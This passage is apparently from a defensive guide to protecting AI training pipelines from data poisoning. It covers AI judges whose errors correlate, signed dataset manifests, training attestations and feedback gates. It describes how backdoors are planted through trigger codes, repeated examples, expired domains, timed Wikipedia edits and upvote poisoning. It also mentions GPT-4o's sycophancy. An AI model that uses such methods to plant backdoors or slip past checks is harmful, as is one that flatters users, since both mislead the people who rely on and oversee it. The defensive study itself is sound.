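where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Ten judges came to about 3.5. Three leading models from different developers (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three came to about 1.4.

The formula describes how much information the votes contain. An approver cares more about how much poison gets past both checks. If each of two checkers misses a fraction m of the bad examples, the fraction that both miss is

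m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m at an assumed 10%, and correlations from Hossain and colleagues in the two middle rows, the results are as follows.

| Two checkers | Correlation of errors | Bad examples that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 1% |
| Same base model, further training with different random seeds | 0.36–0.39 | 4.2–4.5% |
| Leading models from different developers | 0.56 | 6.0% |
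| Identical errors | 1 | 10% |

Two exact copies would presumably fall between the second row and the last, since they differ only in the randomness of their answers. Oddly, leading models from different developers did worse than two versions of one small model, but the two figures come from different groups of judges. Hossain and colleagues found that changing the developer made little difference among leading models, but their experiment doesn't show why.

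A small open model shared far fewer errors with the leading models, with a correlation of 0.07. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time. If a checker that misses 34% of bad examples is added to one that misses 10%, about 4.4% would pass both with that correlation, so the second checker's mistakes offset much of the benefit of sharing fewer errors.

Other studies find that models share errors. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. One pair from different companies gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A company that buys two products to get independent judgments could end up with near-duplicates.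 In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions, though some answers may have leaked into the training data. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports shared errors even between language models and models built for making decisions.

None of the models in these experiments were asked to look for poison, and an attacker can also choose examples that the checkers are likely to miss. If a model misses nearly everything, as the judge in the Phantom Transfer experiments did, running it again does not help.

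Using models from different developers helps more against backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI from several companies and have the models check each other's work, since an insider at one company can't reach another's weights. Poison on a public web page could still end up in more than one of the models. For the support company, the most independent second check on an AI approver is probably a person who asks the vendor and the support manager where the data came from, because their answers don't depend on how any model reads the text.

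### What the division costs

Companies that build large models write many filters, and Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing these among teams. One team might detect spam while another looks for hidden messages, so that no single insider understands the whole pipeline well enough to write poison that gets through all of it. They admit that this slows people down and may produce worse filters. It also concentrates knowledge, because a few people still have to understand how the parts fit together, and those few become more powerful and more attractive to recruit. Dividing the filters may be worthwhile for a company that filters the whole web. At the support company, which has one filter and three engineers, it would mostly stop colleagues from finding each other's bugs.

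A broader drawback is that people who prepare data may lose touch with people who use it. The best-known study of this is Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. Between May and July 2020, they interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were applying AI in areas such as cancer detection and road safety. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early data problem causes growing trouble later, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a given project.

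Poor contact was one of several causes. The most common trigger, reported in 54.7% of the interviews, was physical conditions that changed or didn't match the tidy training data, as when wind moved a traffic camera. Interviewees also described developers making decisions about data without knowing enough about the subject (43.4%), conflicting incentives between developers and the people collecting data (32.1%), and poor documentation between organisations (20.8%).

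In one wildlife project, field staff forgot to reset a GPS app, which recorded positions every hour instead of every five minutes and made the data useless. A robotics team lost four months of medical data after collaborators changed its format without understanding the context. The teams with the fewest cascades ran their models often, kept clear records and worked closely with field partners and subject experts. If a company separates duties by stopping this kind of collaboration, it may get fewer deliberate errors but more accidental ones. Nobody in the study had divided duties for security, however, so it didn't measure how large the increase in accidental errors would be.

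The interviews by Gopinath and colleagues suggest that the problem persists in more mature organisations, at least in the car industry, where most of their participants worked. Teams could explain their own source, model or check, but nobody was responsible for the whole chain. A defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. A company that divides its duties could make one person responsible for the whole record, from the original source to the released model, and give that person read-only access to everything.

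Information about failures can cross the boundary in the same way. When the support model gives a customer a wrong answer, the releaser can send the curator a report with the question, the answer, and the versions of the model and dataset. He could also search a copy of the training data, with customers' names removed, for examples that might have caused the mistake. The curator then writes any correction herself, and it goes to the approver like every other change.

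A dishonest releaser can use the report to poison the model. For example, the releaser might complain that the model wrongly refuses refunds to customers who quote a certain code, and an honest curator might respond by unknowingly writing the poisoned examples. The approver should therefore see the report alongside the change and ask someone other than the releaser whether the code exists.

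## How do storage and training systems enforce the division?

The engineer with the refund trick can ignore a written policy, so the support company's computers have to enforce its division of duties. Suppose a vendor delivers 600 conversations about a new returns policy to replace 600 outdated ones among the 10,000 training examples. Once the approver has accepted them, the systems must ensure that the model is trained on exactly those conversations and that nobody can deploy a different model. This requires a quick way to check whether two large collections of text are identical.

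### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash. With a strong function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. A hash tree combines the hashes of many records into a single hash, called the root. The system hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only the root is left.

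A toy version is simple enough to work out by hand, but far too weak for real use. A word's hash is the sum of its letters, numbered from A = 1 to Z = 26. Two hashes are combined by taking the last two digits of 3 times the left one plus 7 times the right one. The dataset is four replies to customers who want a refund, and someone changes the second reply from "NO" to "YES".

| | Hash before the change | Hash after the change |
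|---|---|---|
| Record 1: YES | 49 | 49 |
| Record 2: NO, later YES | 29 | 49 |
| Record 3: WAIT | 53 | 53 |
| Record 4: HOLD | 39 | 39 |
| Records 1 and 2 combined | 50 | 90 |
| Records 3 and 4 combined | 32 | 32 |
| Root | 74 | 94 |

The different root shows that something has changed. The combined hash of records 3 and 4 is still 32, so the company can ignore them and work down the other half to find the altered record. With 10,000 conversations, this search takes about 14 steps. An attacker could get past the toy function by changing "NO" to "ON", since the letters add up to the same number, but no comparable trick is known for SHA-256.

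A digital signature ties a hash to a person or program. The approver keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The approver's software signs the root hash with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key signed that exact hash. Because the root hash depends on every record, one signature covers all 10,000 conversations.

The signature proves that the holder of the approver's key approved this exact data, but not that the data is harmless or even that the approver read it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists help against dataset poisoning among the benefits of signing, but signing helps only against poison added after the signature. If the refund conversations were already in the batch when it was signed, the signature protects them from alteration like the rest of the data.

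### One batch, from upload to release

The vendor uploads its 600 conversations to a quarantine area, which no training job can read. The vendor's account can add files there but can't change them. The system hashes each file as it arrives, so the company can later ask the vendor to confirm what it sent.

A filter program reads the quarantine area under its own account and writes what passes to a second area. The engineer who maintains the filter can't log in as that account. Anyone who steals the account can add poison after filtering, which takes far fewer documents than getting poison past the filter, as the filter arithmetic showed. The company can catch this by having a different account run the same filter on the same files and comparing the root hashes of the two outputs. This works as long as the filter makes no random choices, and for 600 conversations it takes almost no computing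 time.

The curator edits and labels the filtered conversations, then proposes a new version of the dataset. The system immediately freezes the proposal and computes its root hash, so she can't show the approver a clean batch and change it while he is reading. He can see the frozen version, its history and its differences from the last approved version, but he can't edit any of it. The system also rejects his approval if he edited any part of the batch before it was proposed.

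After approval, a copying program writes a copy of the dataset, called the snapshot, to write-once storage, which accepts new files but prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting them before a set date. The manifest, stored next to the snapshot, lists the files, their hashes, the root hash, the sources and the version of the filter. The curator and the approver each recompute the root hash from the snapshot and, if it matches the root hash of the version they agreed on, sign the manifest with their own keys.

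AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, a page of guidance from Amazon's cloud business, advises companies to record who changed training data, what they changed and when, and to keep old versions of data and models so that they can go back. It doesn't recommend write-once storage or a second approver. A version history helps a company find and undo a bad change, but a job that always reads the latest version may already have trained on it. With write-once storage, the company can't erase a customer's old ticket from a locked snapshot on request, so it should remove personal details before locking the data and keep the lock period fairly short.

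Before training starts, a launcher program recomputes the snapshot's root hash, checks both signatures on the manifest and stops if any check fails. When training ends, the training system signs a record that contains the hash of the new model's weights and the hash of the manifest. The release system checks the signature on this record and confirms that the weights match. It then uses the manifest's hash to find the manifest and checks the curator's and approver's signatures. A model trained elsewhere has no valid record, so the release system rejects it.

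| Account | May read | May write or sign | What a thief could still do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Nothing | Adds files to quarantine | Deliver poison in the vendor's name |
| Filter | Quarantine | Writes to the filtered area | Add poison after filtering, or drop good examples |
| Curator | Filtered area, snapshots | Proposes versions, signs manifests | Propose poison with a plausible reason |
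| Approver | Proposals and their history, snapshots | Signs manifests, writes no data | Approve a bad proposal, but only one that somebody else made |
| Copying program | Approved proposals | Adds snapshots, changes none | Store a false snapshot, which the launcher rejects |
| Training | Snapshots, base model | Writes models, signs their records | Train on other data and sign a false record |
| Release | Signed models, manifests | Changes the live model | Bring back an older approved model |

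The entry for the release account is accurate only if the live servers check the signatures themselves, because anyone who steals the account can delete a check that is in the release script.

The table omits the administrators who decide which public keys the systems trust. One of them could add two keys of his own and sign as both curator and approver, so any change to the trusted keys should also require two people. Malware on the approver's laptop could also display a clean batch while he signs a different one. To prevent this, the company can have him recompute the hash on a machine that the curator and her tools can't reach.

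### Content that changes after approval

The support company stores the vendor's files rather than links to them. Publishers of large image datasets often can't do this because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Instead, they publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures, which may have changed since the list was published.

An outsider can exploit the delay by buying an expired web domain and serving new images from its old addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of hundreds of millions of images. They bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have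 poisoned.

Researchers tested data poisoning on a private copy of LAION-400M. By poisoning 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, they made a model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts. They also checked two of the datasets they studied for signs that anyone had already used the attack and found none.

Their second attack shows that write-once storage can preserve errors that someone would soon have corrected if the data is frozen too early. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but AI developers train on periodic copies of the site. The copying program visited articles in a predictable order, so the researchers could predict the time of most visits to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could therefore edit an article just before it was copied, and the copy would keep the edit even after a volunteer removed it from the site. The researchers made no edits themselves,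 but they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way.

They suggested holding each copy for a day before publishing it and applying corrections from trusted editors in the meantime. They estimated that a one-day hold would catch 90% of the edits that editors eventually undo, compared with 50% for a five-minute hold. The support company could similarly quarantine each delivery for a few days, in case the vendor discovers a problem.

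The remedy for the image lists was to publish a SHA-256 hash of every picture, so that download programs could discard any picture that had changed. The maintainers of six datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted them, and the researchers added an option to check hashes to the most popular download program. But three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. Even where hashes exist, people may not use them. Two older face datasets already included hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

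Strict checking also throws away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the rest had presumably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. Requiring exact matches would have excluded 62% of the images still available.

Carlini and colleagues state that their defences rely on trustworthy maintainers, curators and download tools. A dishonest maintainer can publish the hash of a poisoned picture. They suggest public logs of each dataset's contents, which would at least stop a maintainer from secretly giving different versions to different users. The second signature on the support company's manifest addresses the same weakness.

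### What existing systems cover

No widely used product does everything in the support company's pipeline, but several systems do parts of it. The simplest keeps data in separate areas, as OWASP recommends. Application engineers, for example, might be able to read training data but not change it. Access limits alone don't prove which data went into a model, so OWASP also recommends keeping a "bill of materials", an inventory of a system's data, models and software with their hashes. OWASP warns that the inventory blocks nothing until the company builds a check that reads it.

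In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane (2021) describe VAMP, a fuller system that they adapted at Microsoft Research from a method for authenticating photos and videos. Every dataset, program and model gets a signed manifest. VAMP can split a large dataset into chunks and hash each one, so a training job can check the data as it arrives. After training, a "transformation manifest" links the model to the manifests of its data, and a ledger preserves the order in which manifests appeared, so nobody can backdate one. Stokes and colleagues give no timings for machine learning. They also assume that VAMP's own servers, tools and certificate authorities are secure, so the system does not protect against an insider who runs them.

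Software companies already use attestations, which are signed statements about how a file was made. in-toto provides a format for these statements, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets levels for how well a company protects its software build process. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that a SLSA record includes the identity of the builder, the instructions and parameters, and the hashes of the build's dependencies. A company can treat a training run as a build, so that the record names the training service, its settings and the hash of the dataset manifest.

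*Atlas* (2025) applies the idea to every step from data preparation to deployment. At each step, a program signs a statement about what it did and includes the hashes of the statements for its inputs. These hashes let someone trace the finished model back to the original data. Atlas also sends the statements to a public log and runs the pipeline inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can certify which code is running.

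Companies have adopted model signing more widely than these longer chains. In April 2025, an industry group within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published version 1.0 of a free signing tool (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The tool hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its own catalogue this way. OpenSSF notes that different teams usually train and deploy a model, and recommends checking the signature every time someone uses the model.

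A signed model may not come with a record of its training data. When version 1.0 came out, Google (2025) called dataset signing a future goal. SciPy's *From Model to Trust* (2025), a conference talk that July, extended the method to datasets, and *Sentry* (2025) also covers both datasets and models. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force but not adopted as a standard, Sharif proposes a single signed chain from training data to the model's answers, because current model signing covers neither the data nor the answers.

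The signing key is safer with a separate program that starts the training job and monitors what it loads. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* suggests that training software could instead sign a model automatically whenever the script saves it. This is convenient and makes people more likely to sign, since they don't have to remember to. But at the support company, the engineer's altered script would then get a valid signature on a poisoned model.

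Some changes also happen after signing. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and configuration files that accompany a model, which companies often leave unsigned. Signing the entire bundle and checking it when the model runs blocks the attack. Companies also commonly compress a model before use by storing its weights less precisely (quantisation). The compressed file has a new hash, so the old signature doesn't cover it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is named for this gap. The support company would have to treat compression as another step with its own signed record. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that each round of fine-tuning also requires a new signature, even though it may change only some of the weights, and that some services combine models, add-ons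 and prompts while running.

The last check, verifying signatures on the servers that download and run models, is often missing. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), companies still have to set it up by hand, even though NVIDIA and others now sign what they publish. Red Hat distributes a tool that runs the check before a model's program can start. This is the right place for it at the support company, because even the release account can't skip it.

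| System | What it adds | Who could still get round it |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's separate areas | Limits on who can change data | Anyone who may write to the training area |
| VAMP, by Stokes and colleagues | Signed links between data, software and model | Whoever runs VAMP's servers |
| in-toto and SLSA | A signed record of the builder, settings and inputs | Whoever controls the training service |
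| *Atlas* | A chain of records, backed by trusted hardware | Whoever gets malicious code approved |
| OpenSSF model signing | Proof that model files haven't changed since signing | Whoever controls the training before signing |

The time needed to sign and check files is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since setting up the accounts and getting every team to use them takes much longer. Sigstore's project page lists one second to sign an 8-kilobyte model file and 0.6 seconds to check it. Those figures don't show how long a large model would take, but at an assumed one gigabyte per second, a single processor core would hash a terabyte in about 17 minutes, and many cores can share the work.

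### Tampering through the training code

A sealed dataset doesn't stop the engineer from adding refund conversations through the training script, and she may not even need new text. Training jobs often mix several sources in chosen proportions, and whoever sets the proportions can repeat some examples and skip others. Suppose the approved data includes five genuine conversations from an old promotion, in which customers who quoted a code got refunds without any checks. Five are probably too few to teach the model a rule. If she sets the job to show each one 50 times, the model sees 250 examples, all from approved data, and the root hash is still correct. Repeats may teach the model less than 250 different examples would, but she can increase the number of repeats.

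She could also start from a base model she has already poisoned, or load the filter's rejects along with the approved files. By controlling the order of the data, she could even push the weights in a direction she chooses.

The company can close most of these routes with a signed training configuration, a file that fixes everything the job will use:

- the hash of the dataset manifest, and how often the job may use each source
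- the hash of the base model
- the exact versions of the training code and all its software libraries
- settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the random seed, the number from which the job derives its random choices

A second engineer reviews and signs this file, and the launcher won't start the run if anything differs from it. Nobody can log in to the machine during the run, and the machine can fetch data only from the snapshot store. Stokes and colleagues call tampering with training software "software poisoning" and want companies to hash the code, packages and containers to guard against it.

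The engineer would now have to get her extra lines past a code reviewer. That is harder than hiding poison in ordinary-looking text, because a script that loads 60 unapproved conversations has to contain them or fetch them from somewhere. But she could hide the lines in one of the many libraries, which a reviewer is unlikely to read in full. An administrator of the computing cluster could also replace the launcher. Trusted hardware of the kind Atlas uses makes this harder because the processor certifies which code ran, though it will also certify a malicious script if the reviewer approved it.

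### Repeating the training run

A second person who repeats a training run with the same configuration will usually get slightly different weights, because computers round numbers and the rounded total depends on the order of addition. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Training processors add huge quantities of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run. The small differences affect every later update. Large runs add further differences when machines fail or the company moves the job to other hardware. Repeating a large run in full would also double its cost.

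An inspector therefore has to accept a close match and can check only part of a long run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out an early version of this idea. The developer saves the training code, the sequence of data and regular copies of the weights (checkpoints), and the inspector receives their hashes. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed using such checkpoints to verify that a developer had trained on no other dataset.

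Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed tests for this. The inspector starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data that the developer says came next, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If W₀ is the first checkpoint, W₁ the one the developer reported and Ŵ₁ the one the inspector obtained, the error is

‖Ŵ₁ − W₁‖ / ½(‖Ŵ₁ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

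The error is the distance between the two results, divided by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. Repeated honest runs show how large the error normally is, and a much larger error suggests undeclared data.

Retraining takes so much compute that an inspector can check only a few segments this way. Choi and colleagues saved 18 checkpoints while training a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. If a developer had tampered with one of 18 segments, an inspector who retrained two at random would have an 11% chance of catching it. The researchers therefore added two tests that need less compute and can cover every segment.

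One test relies on the fact that language models predict text they have just trained on better than similar text they haven't seen. The inspector takes a sample from each segment and checks that the model's predictions for it improved at the right checkpoint. This exposes a developer who invented checkpoints or skipped some of the declared data. The other test requires the developer to order the data using a random seed computed from the hashes of all the records. Changing one bit of one record produces a completely different order, so a developer can't train on one dataset and afterwards find a cleaner one that fits the same checkpoints. With samples of 1%, the two tests together take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any segments the inspector retrains.

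Extra data is harder to catch, because an inspector can't test for records he doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues secretly added data to a single training segment, in amounts equal to 5% of the segment when the data came from a different source and 50% when it came from the same source. The weights moved unusually far, and retraining confirmed the difference. They say the method doesn't detect small additions and can't yet find backdoors. An attacker could also edit the weights slightly and stay within the normal error. The method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the data doesn't exist before the run. Since a few hundred documents can be enough for a simple backdoor, these tests would catch a developer who lied about much of the training data but probably not the support company's engineer.

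The company has an advantage over a developer of very large models. Fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations takes little time, so a second engineer can repeat the whole run from the signed configuration, several times if necessary, to learn how much honest runs differ. The engineer can then compare the weights and answers of the model awaiting release with those of the repeated runs. Sixty added conversations would be 0.6% of the data, well below any share Choi and colleagues tested, so nobody knows whether the effect would stand out from the variation between honest runs.

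Some researchers want to replace the inspector with cryptographic proofs. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, so a company could prove facts about its training data without showing anyone its customers' conversations. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses such proofs to tie a model to a signed, authorised dataset, and reduces the computation needed by not proving every step of the training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proofs for fine-tuning that also cover where the data came from and what rules applied to it, and argues that checking the training means little without credible claims about the data. The support company would need a proof that the model learned only from the approved conversations, but that proof would not show whether approving them was a good decision.

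### Planted test samples

An easier way to check the training job is to plant harmless records in the dataset and see whether the model learned them. The approver may not edit a batch that he approves, so the support manager could upload 20 conversations, each about a made-up product with an unusual name, to the quarantine area along with the vendor's files. The manager then gives the approver a list of these conversations, together with 20 similar ones that stay out of the dataset. After training, the model should predict the planted conversations noticeably better than the ones left out. If it doesn't, the job probably used a different dataset or didn't use all of this one.

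The method detects large substitutions well but small ones poorly. If someone trained the model on a random half of the approved data, the chance that all 20 planted conversations were in that half would be about one in a million. But if the engineer replaced 60 random conversations out of 10,000 with her own, she would have only an 11% chance of removing at least one planted conversation. If she added 60 and removed none, the test would not detect the change.

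She must not be able to recognise the planted conversations either, or she could make sure to keep them. This is difficult because the training account has to read the data, and a search for unknown product names would find them. A model may also learn too little from a single conversation to show a clear difference, so the approver should compare the averages of the two groups. The support manager has to pick names that no customer will ask about, or the model may start offering products the company doesn't sell.

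The company can test the checks by planting failures. Once a month, someone could submit a dataset with one altered record, a manifest with only one signature, and a model with no training record. The launcher should reject the first two, and the release system should reject the third. Without these tests, a missing check is easy to overlook, because legitimate data passes through the pipeline whether or not the check is there.

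## What happens when production data returns to training?

Many companies also train on data from their deployed models. The support company would like to use customers' conversations with its live model, along with their ratings and the corrections its staff make. This data is valuable because it shows what customers ask, but training on it gives anyone who can talk to the model or edit its logs an indirect way to write training data.

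The support company could give up feedback data and accept a model that is slightly out of date. A bank's fraud model needs it, because criminals keep changing their methods and the bank learns which payments were fraudulent only when customers dispute them. Recommendation models also depend on recent clicks and purchases.

Some models also learn from the results of their own predictions. A draft outline from NIST (2026) on securing AI systems gives two examples. One model predicts equipment failures, and its owner updates it based on the maintenance that was actually needed. The other screens job applicants, and its owner updates it after interviews and hires. A recruiter who falsely records certain hires as unsuccessful is mislabelling training data. The next model may reject similar applicants, so the company never learns how they would have performed. The company can limit this by interviewing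 a small random sample of the applicants the model rejected.

### Tay and the spam filters

The usual example of users corrupting a model is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016 and shut down within 16 hours because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft had promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". But Fortune (2016) reported that part of the problem seemed to be that Tay was designed to repeat users' statements, apparently without filtering out racist terms. Users could tell it to "repeat after me", and repeating a sentence requires no training. Some offensive answers came without that command, but outsiders can't tell whether Tay had learned them from users. Tay is therefore weak evidence about data poisoning, though it is good evidence that people will quickly abuse an unfiltered public chatbot.

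Spam filters provide better evidence. In an early experiment, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages (*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*). They could also stop a victim from receiving particular emails.

Attackers have also tried this on live systems. According to Securelist, Kaspersky's security site, organised spam groups tried to mislead Google's spam filter by marking large amounts of spam as "not spam". In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), the security researcher Elie Bursztein described this kind of attack as the most common form of data poisoning he saw. The second type he saw was "feedback weaponization", in which attackers abuse feedback tools, for example by reporting a rival's honest content as spam.

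### Poisoning a chatbot by upvote

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that users can harm a chatbot by rating its answers, even though they can't write those answers themselves. In one attack, the user tells the model to flip a coin. It should reply that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle if the coin lands heads, and that no such species exists if it lands tails. The user then upvotes the false answer whenever it appears.

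The attack uses a coin flip because the attacker can't upvote an answer the model never gives, and upvoting one it always gives teaches it very little. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of trials, so the trick can draw false answers from a strong model too, but the researchers didn't train GPT-5 on the votes.

The main training runs used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and a method that makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted answers less likely. The training set had 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The attacker's votes were simulated, and nothing was submitted to a live service.

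In a test with two possible answers, the model chose the false one about wags 5% of the time before the attack and 51% after it, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. For false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the stock market, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. It was still 73% when the researchers mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 clean ones. As in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

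These figures make the attack look stronger than it was, because customers rarely choose between two prepared answers. When the researchers asked the model what a wag was, it gave its original answer, even after training on up to 2,000 poisoned ratings. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. With DPO, another common training method, the reported effect was only 11% on two-option questions and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues call the DPO effect comparable to their main results, but it looks much weaker.

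The attack on programming worked better. With 200 poisoned ratings, the model wrote code that skipped a basic security check in 60% of open-ended tasks. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. The refund trick involves both, since the support model already grants refunds but has never seen the invented code. A short test of general knowledge wouldn't have exposed any of these attacks, because the models' scores hardly changed.

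Feedback can also change a model without an attack. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 account of GPT-4o's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter and agree with users.

Hillel and colleagues describe the attacker as a single user, but they counted ratings rather than accounts. A company would have a good chance of noticing 200 coin-flip requests from one customer. If it accepted only two ratings from each account, the attacker would need 100 accounts.

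### A one-way gate

The support company can't stop customers from submitting bad records, but it can stop them from deciding which records enter training. The same applies to the staff who run the live service. A one-way gate lets records move from production towards training, while the only thing that moves the other way is an approved model. It could work as follows:

1. The live service copies every finished conversation into quarantine. Its account can add records there but can't read, change or delete them.
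2. The records wait for 30 days, which is how long customers have to return goods. In that time the company will discover some fake accounts and disputed payments, and it can drop every record connected with them.
3. A program that production staff can't change checks that each account belongs to a real customer. It then picks at most two records per account at random and removes personal details.
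4. The program looks for unusual records. OWASP suggests two thresholds, so that the program discards very unusual records and sends moderately unusual ones to a person.
5. A curator with no access to production selects from what remains and corrects the answers where necessary.
6. An approver checks the batch and signs it. From here on, the company stores and verifies it like the vendor's files.

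The service has to send the curator every conversation, or an operations engineer could withhold those in which the model correctly refused a refund. If the service numbers conversations as they begin, the curator can spot missing records from gaps in the numbering.

The curator also has to decide how to use the ratings. If an upvote automatically makes an answer a good example, customers are labelling the training data. The curator could instead use ratings only to find conversations worth reading, then judge the answers herself. This takes more staff time, but it blocks the direct route that Hillel and colleagues used.

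An engineer who controls the live service can still add fake conversations to the data before it reaches the gate. The check against customer records helps only if she can't edit those records too. She could also alter what real customers wrote, so a separate system should keep its own copy of incoming messages for comparison. OWASP warns that checks for unusual records can remove rare but valid examples and miss well-disguised poison.

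### What a cap costs the attacker and the company

Suppose that an attack needs 250 accepted records, the number that worked in the pre-training experiments by Souly and colleagues. If each account may contribute at most two, the attacker needs at least 125 accounts. He needs more if the curator rejects some of his records. With k poisoned records needed, a cap of c per account and a fraction a of capped records accepted, the expected number of accounts is about

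k / (c × a)

If the curator accepts a random tenth of the records, the attacker needs about 1,250 accounts. Random selection helps because it reduces the number of poisoned records in training, which adding clean data does not do.

An attacker could easily need fewer than 125 accounts to poison the support company's model. If 50 to 90 poisoned examples are enough, as in the fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attacker needs only 25 to 45 accounts. The cap also has to limit each account's total across all the batches the company still trains on. If the company allowed two records per account each month and kept them all, an attacker with 11 accounts could contribute more than 250 in a year.

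The cost of 125 accounts depends mainly on what the company requires before it counts an account. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, assume that an attacker's costs grow roughly in proportion to the amount of data he controls, since he has to create and maintain the accounts and avoid moderation. At an assumed 50 cents per account, 125 accounts would cost about $63, which would deter almost no one. If the company counted only customers who had placed a $40 order, the attacker would have to spend $5,000. He could recover most of this by returning the goods, so the company holds the records until the return period ends. Stolen customer accounts would also pass the check and might be cheaper.

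A cap also discards data from honest customers. Suppose 10,000 of the company's customers contact support in a given period. Of these, 7,000 have one conversation each, 2,000 have three, 900 have ten, and 100 business customers have 50, for a total of 27,000 conversations.

| Cap per account | Conversations kept | Share of the total | Accounts needed for 250 poisoned records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 37% | 250 |
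| 2 | 13,000 | 48% | 125 |
| 5 | 18,000 | 67% | 50 |
| 10 | 23,000 | 85% | 25 |
| 50 | 27,000 | 100% | 5 |

With a cap of two, the company loses just over half of its conversations. This may not matter much, since it fine-tunes on only 10,000 examples. The bigger problem is that the cap removes 96% of the conversations with business customers, who may have problems that nobody else reports. The company could set a higher cap for customers with a long history of orders, but an attacker would then gain more by stealing their accounts. It could also let the curator read the surplus conversations and write new examples about the problems she finds there.

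A company can also make the attack harder by raising the number of poisoned records it needs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest estimating that number by planting a crude backdoor in the company's own training data and finding the smallest share of poisoned records at which the model learns it. Their backdoor was easier to learn than any realistic one, so a real attack should need more. By searching for training settings that resisted the crude backdoor, they made models three to five times harder to poison with only a slight loss of accuracy. If the support company managed a threefold increase, the attacker would need 375 accounts instead of 125. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested models that sort images and text into categories, so the gain for a chatbot could be quite different.

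### Fast retraining or careful review

The gate delays the model's learning from new conversations. If review and training take three days after the 30-day quarantine, the newest conversation in a model is 33 days old on the day of release and, with monthly releases, about 63 days old when the next model arrives. The support company can accept this delay because products and policies don't change much in two months, and staff can write examples about urgent changes themselves. A fraud model two months behind could let a lot of stolen money through.

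Some companies therefore update a model continuously, adjusting its weights as new records arrive. The main differences from scheduled batches are as follows.

| | Continuous updating | Monthly batches with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the model learns | Minutes or hours | About one to two months in this example |
| Who can check the data first | Only a program | A program, a curator and an approver |
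| What an attacker can find out | Whether each attempt worked, almost immediately | Whether it worked, after the next release |
| What the company must save for a rollback | Frequent copies of the weights and the order of the records | Each released model and its dataset |

When a model is updated continuously, nobody approves the data, so the separation between curator and releaser disappears. The people who write the automatic checks decide what the model learns, and anyone who can change those checks can both curate the data and release the model. Attackers can also improve their attacks by trial and error, since they can see within hours what gets through.

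A company can avoid much of this conflict by letting some parts of the system change faster than others. A bank could add a stolen card to a blocklist within minutes but retrain its fraud model only once a week. If an entry is wrong, the bank can simply delete it, which isn't possible with something a model has learned. Someone could also abuse the blocklist by reporting an innocent customer's card, so entries could expire after a few days unless an employee confirms them.

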